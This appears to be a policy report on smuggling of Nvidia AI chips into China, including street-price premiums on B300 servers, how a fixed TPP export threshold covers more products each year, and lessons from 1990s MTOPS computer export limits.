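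Nvidia reported worldwide data-centre revenue of $115.2 billion in the year to January 2025 and $193.7 billion in the following year. At manufacturers' prices, smuggled chips were worth 3.7% of the first figure (90% interval about 1.4% to 9.5%) and 4.5% of the second (1.8% to 12%). These shares are slightly too high, because part of the price of a server goes to its maker rather than to Nvidia. They are close to Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips supply 3% of the world's AI computing power.

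Nvidia's revenue already includes the sale of chips that are later smuggled. Smugglers usually divert chips after Nvidia has sold them to a server maker or cloud company, so Nvidia gets its normal price and the smugglers and dealers keep the markup. In 2024 the trade was worth less than a third of Nvidia's lawful H20 sales to China.

### The street premium

The street premium is the amount by which a smuggled chip's price in China exceeds the US price. Wu and Olcott reported that it was about 50% on racks of B200s in July 2025. These racks had cost more than 4 million yuan when they first arrived in quantity in mid-May, which implies a premium of at least 80% then. Two months of steady deliveries brought the price down. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said there was "no shortage".

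Later reports mostly cover the B300, which Nvidia began shipping in September 2025. The earliest prices, from industry sources who spoke to Reuters, appear in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Corriere del Ticino's *«In Cina prezzi record sul mercato nero per i chip di Nvidia»* (2026) summarises what traders told the Financial Times in June. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caijing, collects price quotes from Shenzhen up to October. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) and Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) give prices for November. 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026) cites the latest price, from the South China Morning Post.

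The table converts yuan at seven to the dollar. The US price of an eight-chip B300 server was about $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 by April 2026. The later rows use the April price, on the assumption that it has not changed since.

| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan | $0.57 million | 1.1 | The Standard |
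| April 2026 | about 7 million yuan | $1.0 million | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | 2.1 | Corriere del Ticino |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | $2.1 million | 3.9 | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | at least 17 million yuan | $2.4 million | 4.4 | 财经杂志 |
| 9 November 2026 | – | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
| 26 November 2026 | – | up to $3.4 million | 6.2 | Ferreira |
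| 3 December 2026 | – | $3 million | 5.5 | 方 |

The multiples depend on the US price. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, another account of the June report, gives a US price of nearly $400,000 for Nvidia's own version of the server, which would make the June multiple about 2.9.

### Scarcity and risk

A premium has to cover the costs of smuggling: front companies, freight, brokers' commissions, import tax, and the risk of losing the goods or going to prison. If smugglers can bring in as many servers as buyers want, competition should keep the premium close to these costs. If they can't, buyers bid against each other and the premium can rise far above those costs.

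In late 2025 the premium on a B300 server was only about 14%. China charges 13% value-added tax on imports, so the tax could account for nearly all of the premium if the traders paid it. Smuggling must have been cheap, and the smugglers can't have been very worried about arrest. Buyers also had reason to want a discount, since Nvidia does not service or repair smuggled machines. According to Tom's Hardware, the abundant smuggled supply had also once made chips cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

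Traders blame the rise in 2026 on enforcement. They told the Financial Times that supplies shrank after Washington stepped up its investigations at the end of 2025, and that Taiwan and Malaysia had tightened their checks too. The sources in The Standard pointed to the Supermicro prosecution in March. But demand was also growing. The same article cites Morgan Stanley's finding that by February and March, use of models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba had risen as much as six- or sevenfold from December. Higher demand would have raised prices even if smugglers had brought in as many chips as before, so we can't tell from the premium how far the number of smuggled chips fell.

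Events in November give clearer evidence that the border was the obstacle. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that, after the remote-access rule, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia began looking for American customers for their spare capacity. The hourly rent for a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, while 方 reports that rents in China rose by nearly 10% from the middle of November. A worldwide shortage would have pushed up rents in both countries.

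The November prices are less reliable because they are mostly asking prices. A Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock, and 财经杂志 followed a broker who spent two months looking for one without closing a deal. One evening he went to a hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying and found 40 or 50 people waiting outside and in the lobby. Everyone he asked was another middleman. A single server can be advertised many times, with each broker adding a commission.

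Rental income is another reason to doubt that many buyers paid $3 million. Eight B300s rented at the US rate for every hour of the year would bring in about $504,000, so a $3 million server would take six years to earn back its price, before electricity. In April, when a server cost about 7 million yuan and rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month, it would have taken about three years. Some companies may pay the higher price because they need the machines and can't get them any other way, but a data-centre operator would need much higher rents to justify it.

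High prices also make it risky to extend the dollar estimate to 2026. Ten thousand B300s fill 1,250 servers, which would have cost about $0.7 billion in late 2025 and would cost $3.75 billion at the December price. At that higher price, the trade would be worth about as much even if the number of chips fell by four-fifths. A larger dollar figure for 2026 would therefore not mean that more computing power had reached China.

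The shortage has spread to much older chips. Buyers who can't find a B300 are turning to the H200, the H100 and even the A100, according to 方. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of an A100 server rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan by the following June. If each server holds eight chips, the higher price is about $10,700 per chip, roughly what was assumed earlier for an A100 in the smuggling cases.

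## Why a fixed threshold covers more chips every year

In 2026, Chinese buyers turned to servers containing the A100, a chip that Nvidia launched six years earlier. Sellers still need a licence to export the A100 to China because its TPP, the speed rating in the US rules, is 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. Only a few leading products exceeded that limit in 2022, but nearly every new data-centre chip now does, as do the fastest gaming cards.

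### The argument from 2023

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald predicted this in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), two years before they published their estimate of smuggling. Their argument has three premises:

- The US performance limit is fixed.
- Chips improve, with performance per dollar doubling roughly every two years.
- The market for AI chips grows by about 30% a year.

More products therefore exceed the limit each year, and the world's stock of controlled chips grows quickly. Smugglers usually buy in third countries, so a larger world stock gives them what Fist and Grunewald call "more opportunities for diversion."

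They estimated that there were about 1 million exported controlled chips in October 2023. They also designed an inspection programme that could cope with 70 million, which they thought would be enough for the rest of the decade. Going from 1 million to 70 million in seven years would take growth of about 83% a year, far above the 30% in the premise. The launch of the H100 probably explains most of the difference. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, cite a report that Nvidia planned to make 1.5 million to 2 million H100s in 2024, and they assume 5 million leading chips a year from 2025. If output then grew by 30% a year, the stock at the end of 2030 would be, in millions:

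1 + 2 + 5 + 6.5 + 8.5 + 11 + 14.3 + 18.6 ≈ 67

That is close to 70 million, although this sum includes chips that stay in the United States.

Most of this growth comes from production rather than the fixed threshold. Every chip in the sum after the first million exceeds the limit when it leaves the factory, and would do so under most versions of the rule. The fixed threshold enlarges the total by keeping old chips in it. If BIS released each chip from controls four years after its sale, the controlled stock in 2030 would be about 52 million instead of 67 million, so the fixed threshold accounts for a little over a fifth of the total.

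The 4,800 limit has not changed since October 2023, but the A800 and H800 came under the ban that year because BIS changed the rule, not because the chips got faster. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes the policy as a fixed threshold that the Biden administration "progressively lowered". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes gaps in the 2022 controls partly to "overreliance on static criteria", and Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* says static thresholds lead to repeated rule changes. A fixed number can thus be too loose when companies design chips just below it, and too strict a few years later.

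### When a product crosses the limit

The size of the banned market is the product of two quantities:

banned market = Chinese demand for AI chips × share of that demand for products above the limit

Demand here means what buyers would choose if they could buy freely. Smugglers and rental companies now meet some of this demand, so the banned market is larger than the smuggled trade.

The share rises as products cross the limit. Suppose a type of product has performance p today and its performance doubles every d years. After t years its performance is p × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to the limit T and solving for t gives:

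t = d × log₂(T/p)

The logarithm is the number of doublings the product still needs to reach the limit. A chip with a TPP of 1,200 needs two doublings to reach 4,800. If each takes 2.5 years, new versions of the product will come under the ban in five years. A product that starts at 600 needs three doublings, so it crosses the limit 2.5 years later than the first. If BIS doubled the limit to 9,600, every product would cross it just one doubling time later.

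Nvidia's data-centre chips have improved faster than in this example:

| Chips | Increase in TPP | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) to H100 (2022) | 3.2 times | 1.2 years |
| H100 (2022) to B200 (2024) | 2.3 times | 1.7 years |
| A100 (2020) to B200 (2024) | 7.2 times | 1.4 years |

Over the four years, TPP rose by about 64% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same rate in a dataset of 500 systems. Performance per chip in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling about every year and a half. For AI chips in general, the paper cites slower growth, by a factor of 1.38 a year at 16-bit precision, doubling every 2.2 years.

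Most of the B200's performance gain over the H100 comes from having roughly twice as much silicon. Its performance density is only slightly higher, at about 22 compared with 19.4. This makes little difference under the export rules, because both densities are more than three times the limit of 5.92.

Pilz and colleagues faced the same problem as BIS in deciding which machines to count as AI supercomputers. They used a moving threshold, counting a system if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips, so about 280 V100s were enough. By March 2025 the leader had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation, and a system needed about 2,000 H100s. If they had kept the 2019 threshold, two ordinary servers with eight B200s each would count as an AI supercomputer.

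### The gap between lawful and banned chips

A fixed limit also caps the performance of the chips that China may buy, while the best American chips keep improving. The H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, and the B200 has 15 times the H20's TPP. If the TPP of the best American chip keeps doubling every 1.4 years, it will reach 100 times the H20's by about 2028.

This makes buyers willing to pay more for products the ban already covers, though it does not bring more products under the ban. An H100-equivalent cost about $82,000 when bought as H20s, while Megaspeed paid about $15,000 for the same amount of computing power. A buyer could therefore pay a smuggler several times the American price and still spend less per unit of computing power than by buying legally.

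Grunewald and Aird had two main reasons to expect more smuggling. The gap was widening, and China might be willing to spend more on chips as AI became more useful. In 2023 the gap was still narrow because Nvidia could sell the H800, so they expected large-scale smuggling to begin only with Nvidia's next generation of chips, in 2024 or 2025.

The gap is much smaller for memory speed, which TPP doesn't measure. A B200 reads its memory at 8 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for an H20, so a company that mainly serves finished models to users has less reason to smuggle than the TPP figures suggest.

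### Gaming cards, workstations and robots

The limit was meant for data-centre chips, but other products use the same arithmetic units and improve along with them. The table gives approximate TPPs, calculated from Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity.

| Type of product | Earlier chip | TPP | Later chip | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card | RTX 3090 (2020) | 2,270 | RTX 4090 (2022) | 5,290 |
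| Workstation card | RTX A6000 (2020) | 2,480 | RTX 6000 Ada (2022) | 5,830 |
| Computer for robots | Jetson AGX Orin (2022) | 1,100 | Jetson Thor (2025) | 4,140 |

We can test the formula on the RTX 3090, whose TPP was 1.08 doublings short of 4,800. At the general rate of 2.2 years per doubling, gaming cards should have crossed the threshold about 2.3 years after its launch in September 2020, or early in 2023. The RTX 4090 crossed it in October 2022. The match is good, but partly by luck, because products improve in jumps. For example, the next flagship, the RTX 5090 of January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, only 27% above the 4090's.

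Gaming cards with a TPP above 4,800 need only the 25-day notification, but Nvidia still made a slower version of the RTX 4090 for China, the RTX 4090 D, cutting TPP by 11% to about 4,710. For the RTX 5090 D, it had to cut TPP by 29%, to about 4,750. If the next flagship doubles the 5090's performance, Nvidia will have to cut the Chinese version's TPP by nearly two-thirds to stay below 4,800.

AI developers have good reason to want these cards. At its launch price of about $1,600, the RTX 4090 provided roughly 3.3 units of TPP per dollar, compared with 0.6 for an H100 at $25,000. It can run small models well, but it is a poor choice for training a large one because it has far less memory than an H100 and no fast links to other cards.

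Chips for robots and vehicles could be the next to pass the threshold. A new version of Nvidia's Jetson Thor would need to be only 16% faster to pass 4,800. Nvidia could stay under the threshold by making a slower model for China, as it did with the gaming cards, but then the gap between the chips sold to Chinese robot makers and those sold elsewhere would widen too.

Whole installations can also cross a fixed limit, such as the 12,000,000 TPP in the November 2026 rule on remote access. A site that serves Chinese companies with 100 B200s provides 3,600,000 TPP. If its operator replaces the chips one for one and the TPP per chip doubles every 1.4 years, the site will reach the limit after about 2.4 years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks,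 so some large sites will stay outside the rule however powerful their chips become.

### Old chips that stay banned

The V100, launched in 2017, is the newest of Nvidia's leading training chips that sellers may ship to China without a licence. Its TPP is 2,000 and its density is about 2.5. Every successor exceeds the limits, and the V100 has largely disappeared from new installations. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the V100 provided more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 alone provided more than half of the total by July 2024. The share of installed computing power from chips above today's limit therefore rose from less than a tenth to well over half in about three years.

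The A100 went from the best chip available to an ordinary one in the same period, and many will reach the second-hand market as data centres replace them. Most should still work, since Fist and Grunewald estimated that about 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year, which would leave 77% working after five years. Grunewald and Aird cite an estimate of about 1.5 million A100s for Nvidia's annual production. If that is right, more than a million of the chips made in a single year would still work five years later.

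Used chips are harder to track than new ones. Nvidia and the server makers can check who buys a new machine, but they may not know if it is later resold. Fist and Grunewald proposed a registry in which owners would report resales, and contracts requiring large buyers to obtain any necessary licence before reselling. There seem to be no public figures on how many smuggled chips were second-hand.

In China, A100 prices fell for a while, as expected. Grunewald and Aird cite a street price of $19,150 in 2023, when the chip normally sold for about $10,000 elsewhere. If the cost of a given performance halves every two years, a chip that cost $10,000 in mid-2023 would cost about $4,200 by late 2025. The actual price in China was then about $3,600, but the shortage roughly tripled it by June 2026. An old chip gets cheap only if buyers can find better ones, and the ban prevents this when it is enforced.

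The January 2026 change in licensing policy did little to ease exports of old chips from outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. Chips shipped from other countries still face a presumption of denial. A new H200 shipped from the United States could therefore get a licence more easily than a used A100 from a data centre in Malaysia, although the H200 has more than three times the TPP.

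Even an exporter in the United States has to document how many units of the product American customers have received, certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and have an independent laboratory test samples from each shipment. A manufacturer can do this for a large order, but a dealer with 50 used servers probably can't. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the new policy to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year.

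### Whether the banned market grows

A rising share of demand above the limit can drive growth in the banned market only until that share reaches 100%. For data-centre chips, it is already close to 100%. Most of Nvidia's recent products below the limit are ones it weakened for China.

Gaming cards and robot chips are still some way below the limit, but they may not add much to the banned market when they cross it. Suppose data-centre chips make up 90% of what Chinese buyers would spend on AI chips, and all of them exceed the limit. If every other product crossed it too, the banned market would grow by a one-time 11%. Demand growth of 30% a year would add that much in about five months.

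Old chips make up a much larger share of the number of controlled chips than of their computing power. In the calculation for 2030 above, chips sold more than four years earlier made up 22% of the stock. If performance per chip grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, they would provide only about 5% of its computing power. A rolling threshold that released them would remove many chips from the ban but keep nearly all the computing power under it.

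Once the share stops rising, the banned market grows only if Chinese demand does. Whether the number of chips or their dollar value then grows depends on how fast chips improve and get cheaper. The table compares these conditions with the growth that Pilz and colleagues found in the world's leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025.

| Unit | The banned market grows if demand for computing power rises faster than … | Yearly growth in leading systems |
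|---|---|---|
| Computing power | zero | 2.5 times |
| Number of chips | performance per chip (about 1.6 times a year) | 1.6 times |
| Dollars | performance per dollar (about 1.3 to 1.4 times a year) | 1.9 times |

The lower figure for performance per dollar comes from dividing 2.5 by 1.9, and the higher one from the two-year doubling that Fist and Grunewald assumed. The leading systems met all three conditions easily. But if Chinese demand for computing power grew by only 20% a year, buyers would want fewer controlled chips each year and spend less on them, while still getting more computing power.

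The dollar value of old chips can fall even while more people buy them. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, e. If the price of a chip falls by half, buyers want 2^e times as many, and total spending changes by a factor of 2^(e−1):

- If e is 0.5, sales rise by 41% and spending falls by 29%.
- If e is 1, sales double and spending stays the same.
- If e is 1.5, sales rise by 183% and spending rises by 41%.

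Nobody seems to have measured e for controlled chips in China. Spending on leading systems nearly doubled each year while computing got cheaper, which might suggest that e is high, but demand for AI was also rising for other reasons. For used A100s, e could be low, because a buyer who can afford a newer chip saves on electricity and space by choosing it.

Older chips can still be worth a lot when better ones are unavailable. Nvidia launched its Hopper generation in 2022, and sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Those three months of sales were worth more than half of the whole smuggled trade in 2024, at manufacturers' prices.

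Competition from Chinese chips, however, reduces demand for banned foreign chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, more than twice the A100's, and a company that can buy enough of them has little reason to smuggle A100s. TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of the market would fall from 63% to 41.5% in 2025. With that drop, the whole market would have to grow by 52% to keep their sales level. But the controls caused part of the fall, so it doesn't show that buyers with a free choice would have switched.

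The claim that a fixed threshold makes the banned market grow is therefore safest when the market is measured in computing power, where almost any growth in demand is enough. It has probably also held for the number of chips and for dollars, given how fast spending on AI has risen. But most of the growth by all three measures would also have happened under a rolling threshold, because the newest chips would still have been banned.

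### The 16/14-nanometre limit in manufacturing

US controls on chipmaking equipment also use a fixed limit, set by process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean newer generations. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* reports that the 2022 export controls treat logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below as leading-edge, and that the 2023 subsidy conditions under the CHIPS Act, the US programme to support domestic chipmaking, define legacy chips as those made at 28 nm or above, so a 20 nm chip fits neither definition.

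These terms do not describe how old an AI chip is. TSMC made the V100 on a 12 nm process, so it counts as leading-edge in manufacturing even though no one would choose it for a new data centre. Rhodium Group puts the most advanced server and smartphone processors below 5 nm, several generations past the limit.

As with TPP, products cross the limit as their makers adopt newer processes, but many makers have little reason to switch. According to Rhodium Group, people in the industry call 28 nm the "forever node" because it is cheap and good enough for many cars and industrial machines. The doubling time in the formula is effectively infinite for products that stay at 28 nm, so the share of chips below 16/14 nm need not approach 100%. China can also lawfully expand production using older processes that the limit doesn't cover. It had about 31% of the world's legacy production at the end of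 2023, up from 17% in 2015, and was adding capacity fastest between 20 and 40 nm.

A limit in nanometres is also harder to apply than one in TPP, because node names no longer correspond to any one measurement on the chip. *The Node Is Nonsense* describes a proposal by Gargini, the chairman of an international semiconductor roadmap, to replace them with three numbers: the spacing of the transistors' gates, the spacing of the metal wires, and the number of layers of transistors. The same machines can also often make chips on both sides of the limit, which creates what Rhodium Group calls a "blurry divide". For example, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made 7 nm processors with an older type of lithography that legacy factories also use.

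The manufacturing limit can also affect chips unrelated to AI. A due-diligence rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025 requires factories to presume that certain logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below are data-centre AI chips above the performance limit, unless they can show otherwise. As makers of ordinary products move to newer processes, more of their chips fall under this presumption. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule gave designers without approved or authorised status fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

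### Falling costs and better algorithms

A fixed limit on hardware also becomes less effective as AI gets cheaper. Sytsma (2026) models this for dangerous AI capabilities in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research institute RAND. In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge lower that cost, so more actors find it worth having. The gap between what they want and what the government will tolerate widens, even if policy stays the same. Eventually enforcement may cost more than the government can sustain.

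Export controls raise the cost of acquisition, which in this model mainly affects actors who could have decided either way. The controls delay the spread of the technology but do not contain it permanently.

The crossing formula gives a rough estimate of that time. Suppose a control multiplies the price of computing power by m, and the price halves every h years. A buyer who could only just afford a capability without the control must wait h × log₂(m) years. If prices halve every two years, the 14% premium on smuggled B300 servers in late 2025 meant a delay of less than five months. At the December 2026 asking price, 5.5 times the American price, the delay would be almost five years.

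Better algorithms shorten the five-year delay. If they also halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, the cost of that capability would halve every eight months, and the delay would shrink to about 20 months. Lawful chips would become more useful too. At that rate, an unchanged H20 could do in 2.7 years what an H100 can do now. The limit could therefore cover more and more products while doing less to keep any particular capability out of China. This weakening does not apply to the most advanced capabilities, because developers outside China also benefit from better algorithms and have the faster chips.

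Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. The inspection programme that Fist and Grunewald proposed is an example. To be 90% confident of detecting the smuggling of 10,000 chips within any six-month period, inspectors would have to check about one chip in 2,000 each year. A stock of 1 million chips would require about 500 inspections a year, and a stock of 10 million about 5,000. But most of the money would go on staff and offices, so the yearly cost would rise only from about $10.9 million to $11.8 million.

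## Earlier computer export limits that technology overtook

The United States had limited computer exports by a performance threshold for about thirty years before it did the same with AI chips. The government repeatedly raised the threshold as ordinary computers reached it.

### MTOPS

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed a licence to sell almost any computer to a communist country. This became impractical once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department began exempting some models. The fastest computers remained controlled. In 1984 the United States and Japan had agreed to coordinate exports of the ten or so most powerful models, as Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart recount in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study for the US government.

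In 1991 the two governments replaced the list of models with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula, called composite theoretical performance (CTP), estimates a computer's peak speed from its hardware and adjusts for the length of the numbers the computer works on. TPP, the measure for AI chips, is built on the same idea but rates a single chip rather than a whole computer.

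The first draft of the supercomputer definition, in 1988, set the threshold at the peak speed of the Cray-1, a machine from 1976. Engineering workstations soon reached that speed. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the controls because the company's workstations now exceeded the limits. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them instead.

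### The limits for China and Russia

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table gives the level above which a sale to a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed a licence. The first two rows predate the tiers and show the general definition of a supercomputer.

| In force from | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of previous limit |
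|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | 195 | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Military buyers faced a lower limit, 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, until the government dropped the distinction in October 2000.

For the 1992 figure, Goodman and colleagues cite the notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The next two figures appear in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The figures for 1999 to 2001 come from four Bureau of Export Administration rules: *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), two rules titled *Revisions to License Exception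 CTP* (March and October 2000), and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) confirms the last figure. The bureau took its present name, BIS, in 2002.

The number rose by a factor of 974 in ten years, or almost one doubling a year. The rows from 1996 are a better guide, because in the early 1990s sellers to China and Russia also needed licences for slower computers. They give:

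190,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 27, or 4.8 doublings in 6.1 years

The computer export limit rose at a rate of one doubling every 15 months between 1996 and 2002, slightly faster than the TPP of Nvidia's data-centre chips rose between 2020 and 2024. If BIS had raised the AI chip limit at that rate since October 2022, the limit would now be about 45,000 instead of 4,800, and the B200, at 36,000, would be below it.

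The government left the limit at 7,000 for three and a half years and then raised it five times in 31 months.

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The measure, expressed in weighted teraflops, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. Each processor's speed is multiplied by a weight, 0.9 for the vector processors typical of traditional supercomputers and 0.3 for others. Limits in weighted teraflops can't be compared directly with limits in MTOPS, but technology overtook these limits too, and the Bureau of Industry and Security was raising them again in 2016. Adjusted peak performance is also a poor guide to AI chips, which do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Even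 at 64 bits, a single A100 performs 9.7 trillion operations a second, about 50 times the limit that applied to whole computers in 2002.

### The Power Mac G4

In late August 1999, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for ordinary customers. Steve Jobs announced that the US government classified it as a supercomputer and that Apple was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations", according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*. Apple made a television advertisement showing the machine surrounded by tanks.

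The classification was real, but "prohibited" was an exaggeration. Under a defence law passed in November 1997, a company had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Otherwise the company could sell the computer to a civilian buyer without one, as long as it was below the licence limit, which had just risen to 12,300 MTOPS. The Commerce Department ran the system and the Pentagon was one of the agencies that could object, although Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* describes a Pentagon ban.

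The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but a change took effect only 180 days after he justified it to Congress. Clinton sent a report proposing 6,500 on 26 July 1999, five weeks before Apple launched the G4. In its August rule, the Bureau of Export Administration called computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. Sellers still had to file notices for everything above 2,000 until 23 January 2000. According to TechJunkie, the G4 was over the limit for about four months. If the January change ended that restriction, the G4's rating must have been between 2,000 and 6,500.

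Because of the 180-day wait, sellers were working to an outdated level. If computer speed doubles every 15 months, it rises by about 30% in 180 days. Nine days after the 6,500 level took effect, the government announced a level of 12,500, which applied from August 2000. That August it announced 28,000, but by the time that level applied, in February 2001, the licence limit was already 85,000. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

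The outdated level also wasted the government's effort. The same law required officials to visit every computer above the notification level exported to a Tier 3 country and check that it was where it should be. By January 2002 about 700 of these visits were overdue, some of them for computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

### The controllability test

Goodman and colleagues wanted to set the performance threshold by a method that others could repeat and dispute. They argued that export controls on computers make sense only if some important military work needs very fast computers, hostile countries can do that work, and governments can keep the computers from those countries.

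These conditions put a floor and a ceiling on the limit. The floor is whichever is higher:

- the performance of the best computer that governments can't realistically control;
- the performance of the best computers that the target countries already have from other sources.

The ceiling is the performance needed for the least demanding important military use above the floor. A limit between the floor and the ceiling is defensible. A limit below the floor makes companies and officials spend money on controls that do not work, while one above the ceiling allows exports of computers powerful enough for a military use that the controls could have protected.

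Goodman and colleagues judged how controllable a computer was by its size, age and price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units the maker had sold, and whether the maker sold directly or through dealers. They assumed that a workstation became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, when thousands were in use and a second-hand market had developed.

The study put the floor for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The ceiling was based on interviews with engineers in American defence programmes, who named the smallest computer on which they could do their work. Several uses needed 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, including processing radar images and developing acoustic sensors. Another group, including military weather forecasting, started at 10,000. A limit of up to 7,000 was therefore defensible, and the government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers. Its limit of 2,000 for military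 buyers was well below the floor, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

### When the lines cross

The floor rises as ordinary computers improve, while the computing power needed for a given task stays the same or falls as software gets better. Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. When the floor passes the requirement for a military use, controls can no longer restrict that use, and the ceiling moves up to the requirement for the next one. They expected controls to stop working for both groups of uses within five years.

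Export limits on computers fail if no important use requires a computer faster than those governments cannot control. They also fail if the best computers are hardly faster than the uncontrollable ones, because there is then no room for a limit. Faster computers can postpone the first kind of failure by making new uses possible. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) that the case for controls was "much weaker than in the past". They found few uses that were extremely important, within reach of a hostile country and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

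GAO thought the evidence for the floor was weak. The 1995 study gave no data on how many computers were leaking to countries such as China, and did not estimate the cost of stopping them. GAO also found that non-American suppliers sold few fast computers to these countries, and that China's own best machines probably managed about 2,500 MTOPS. The Commerce Department replied that the important question was whether anyone could control American machines once they were on sale everywhere. Both could be right, because a computer with no foreign rival can still be easy to buy from a dealer in a third country.

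In practice, the government based the limits on what the industry expected to sell and paid little attention to military uses. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected to sell 26,000-MTOPS machines widely by early 2001. A government-sponsored study had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines above the previous limit of 20,000. The President's report to Congress mentioned 22 applications. The next big increase also followed the market. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS allowed sales of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

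Very few computers were known to have been diverted, by today's standards. In the main case, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary was fined $8.5 million. One reason may be that buyers had little need for smugglers. After the limit rose in 1996, China bought 77 high-performance computers in 21 months without individual licences. Officials may also have missed cases, since China allowed no inspections until 1998.

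### AI chips under the same test

Today's chips are easier to control in some respects. Dozens of companies made personal computers, whereas Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC supply most AI chips. Eight B200s draw 8 kilowatts, so running many of them takes a data centre, which is hard to hide. The chips are also expensive, with a server of eight B300s costing about $550,000 in the United States. Goodman and colleagues thought that buyers became much scarcer above half a million dollars, but half a million dollars in 1995 is worth roughly a million today, so the server is within reach of more buyers than their figure suggests.

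The number of chips is a much bigger obstacle to tracking. Computer makers told Goodman and colleagues that machines became difficult to track once there were somewhere between 200 and several thousand of them. The H100s that Nvidia reportedly planned to make in 2024 would fill about 190,000 to 250,000 eight-chip servers. Many chips also reach their users through intermediaries, as workstations did.

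The price premium on smuggled chips is a more direct measure of controllability. Goodman and colleagues reasoned that effective controls force buyers to pay more, wait longer and do without the maker's support. By that standard, the controls on B300 servers barely worked in late 2025, when smuggled ones cost little more than the US price. The controls seem to have been much tighter a year later. The chip had not changed, so controllability must depend on enforcement as well as the product.

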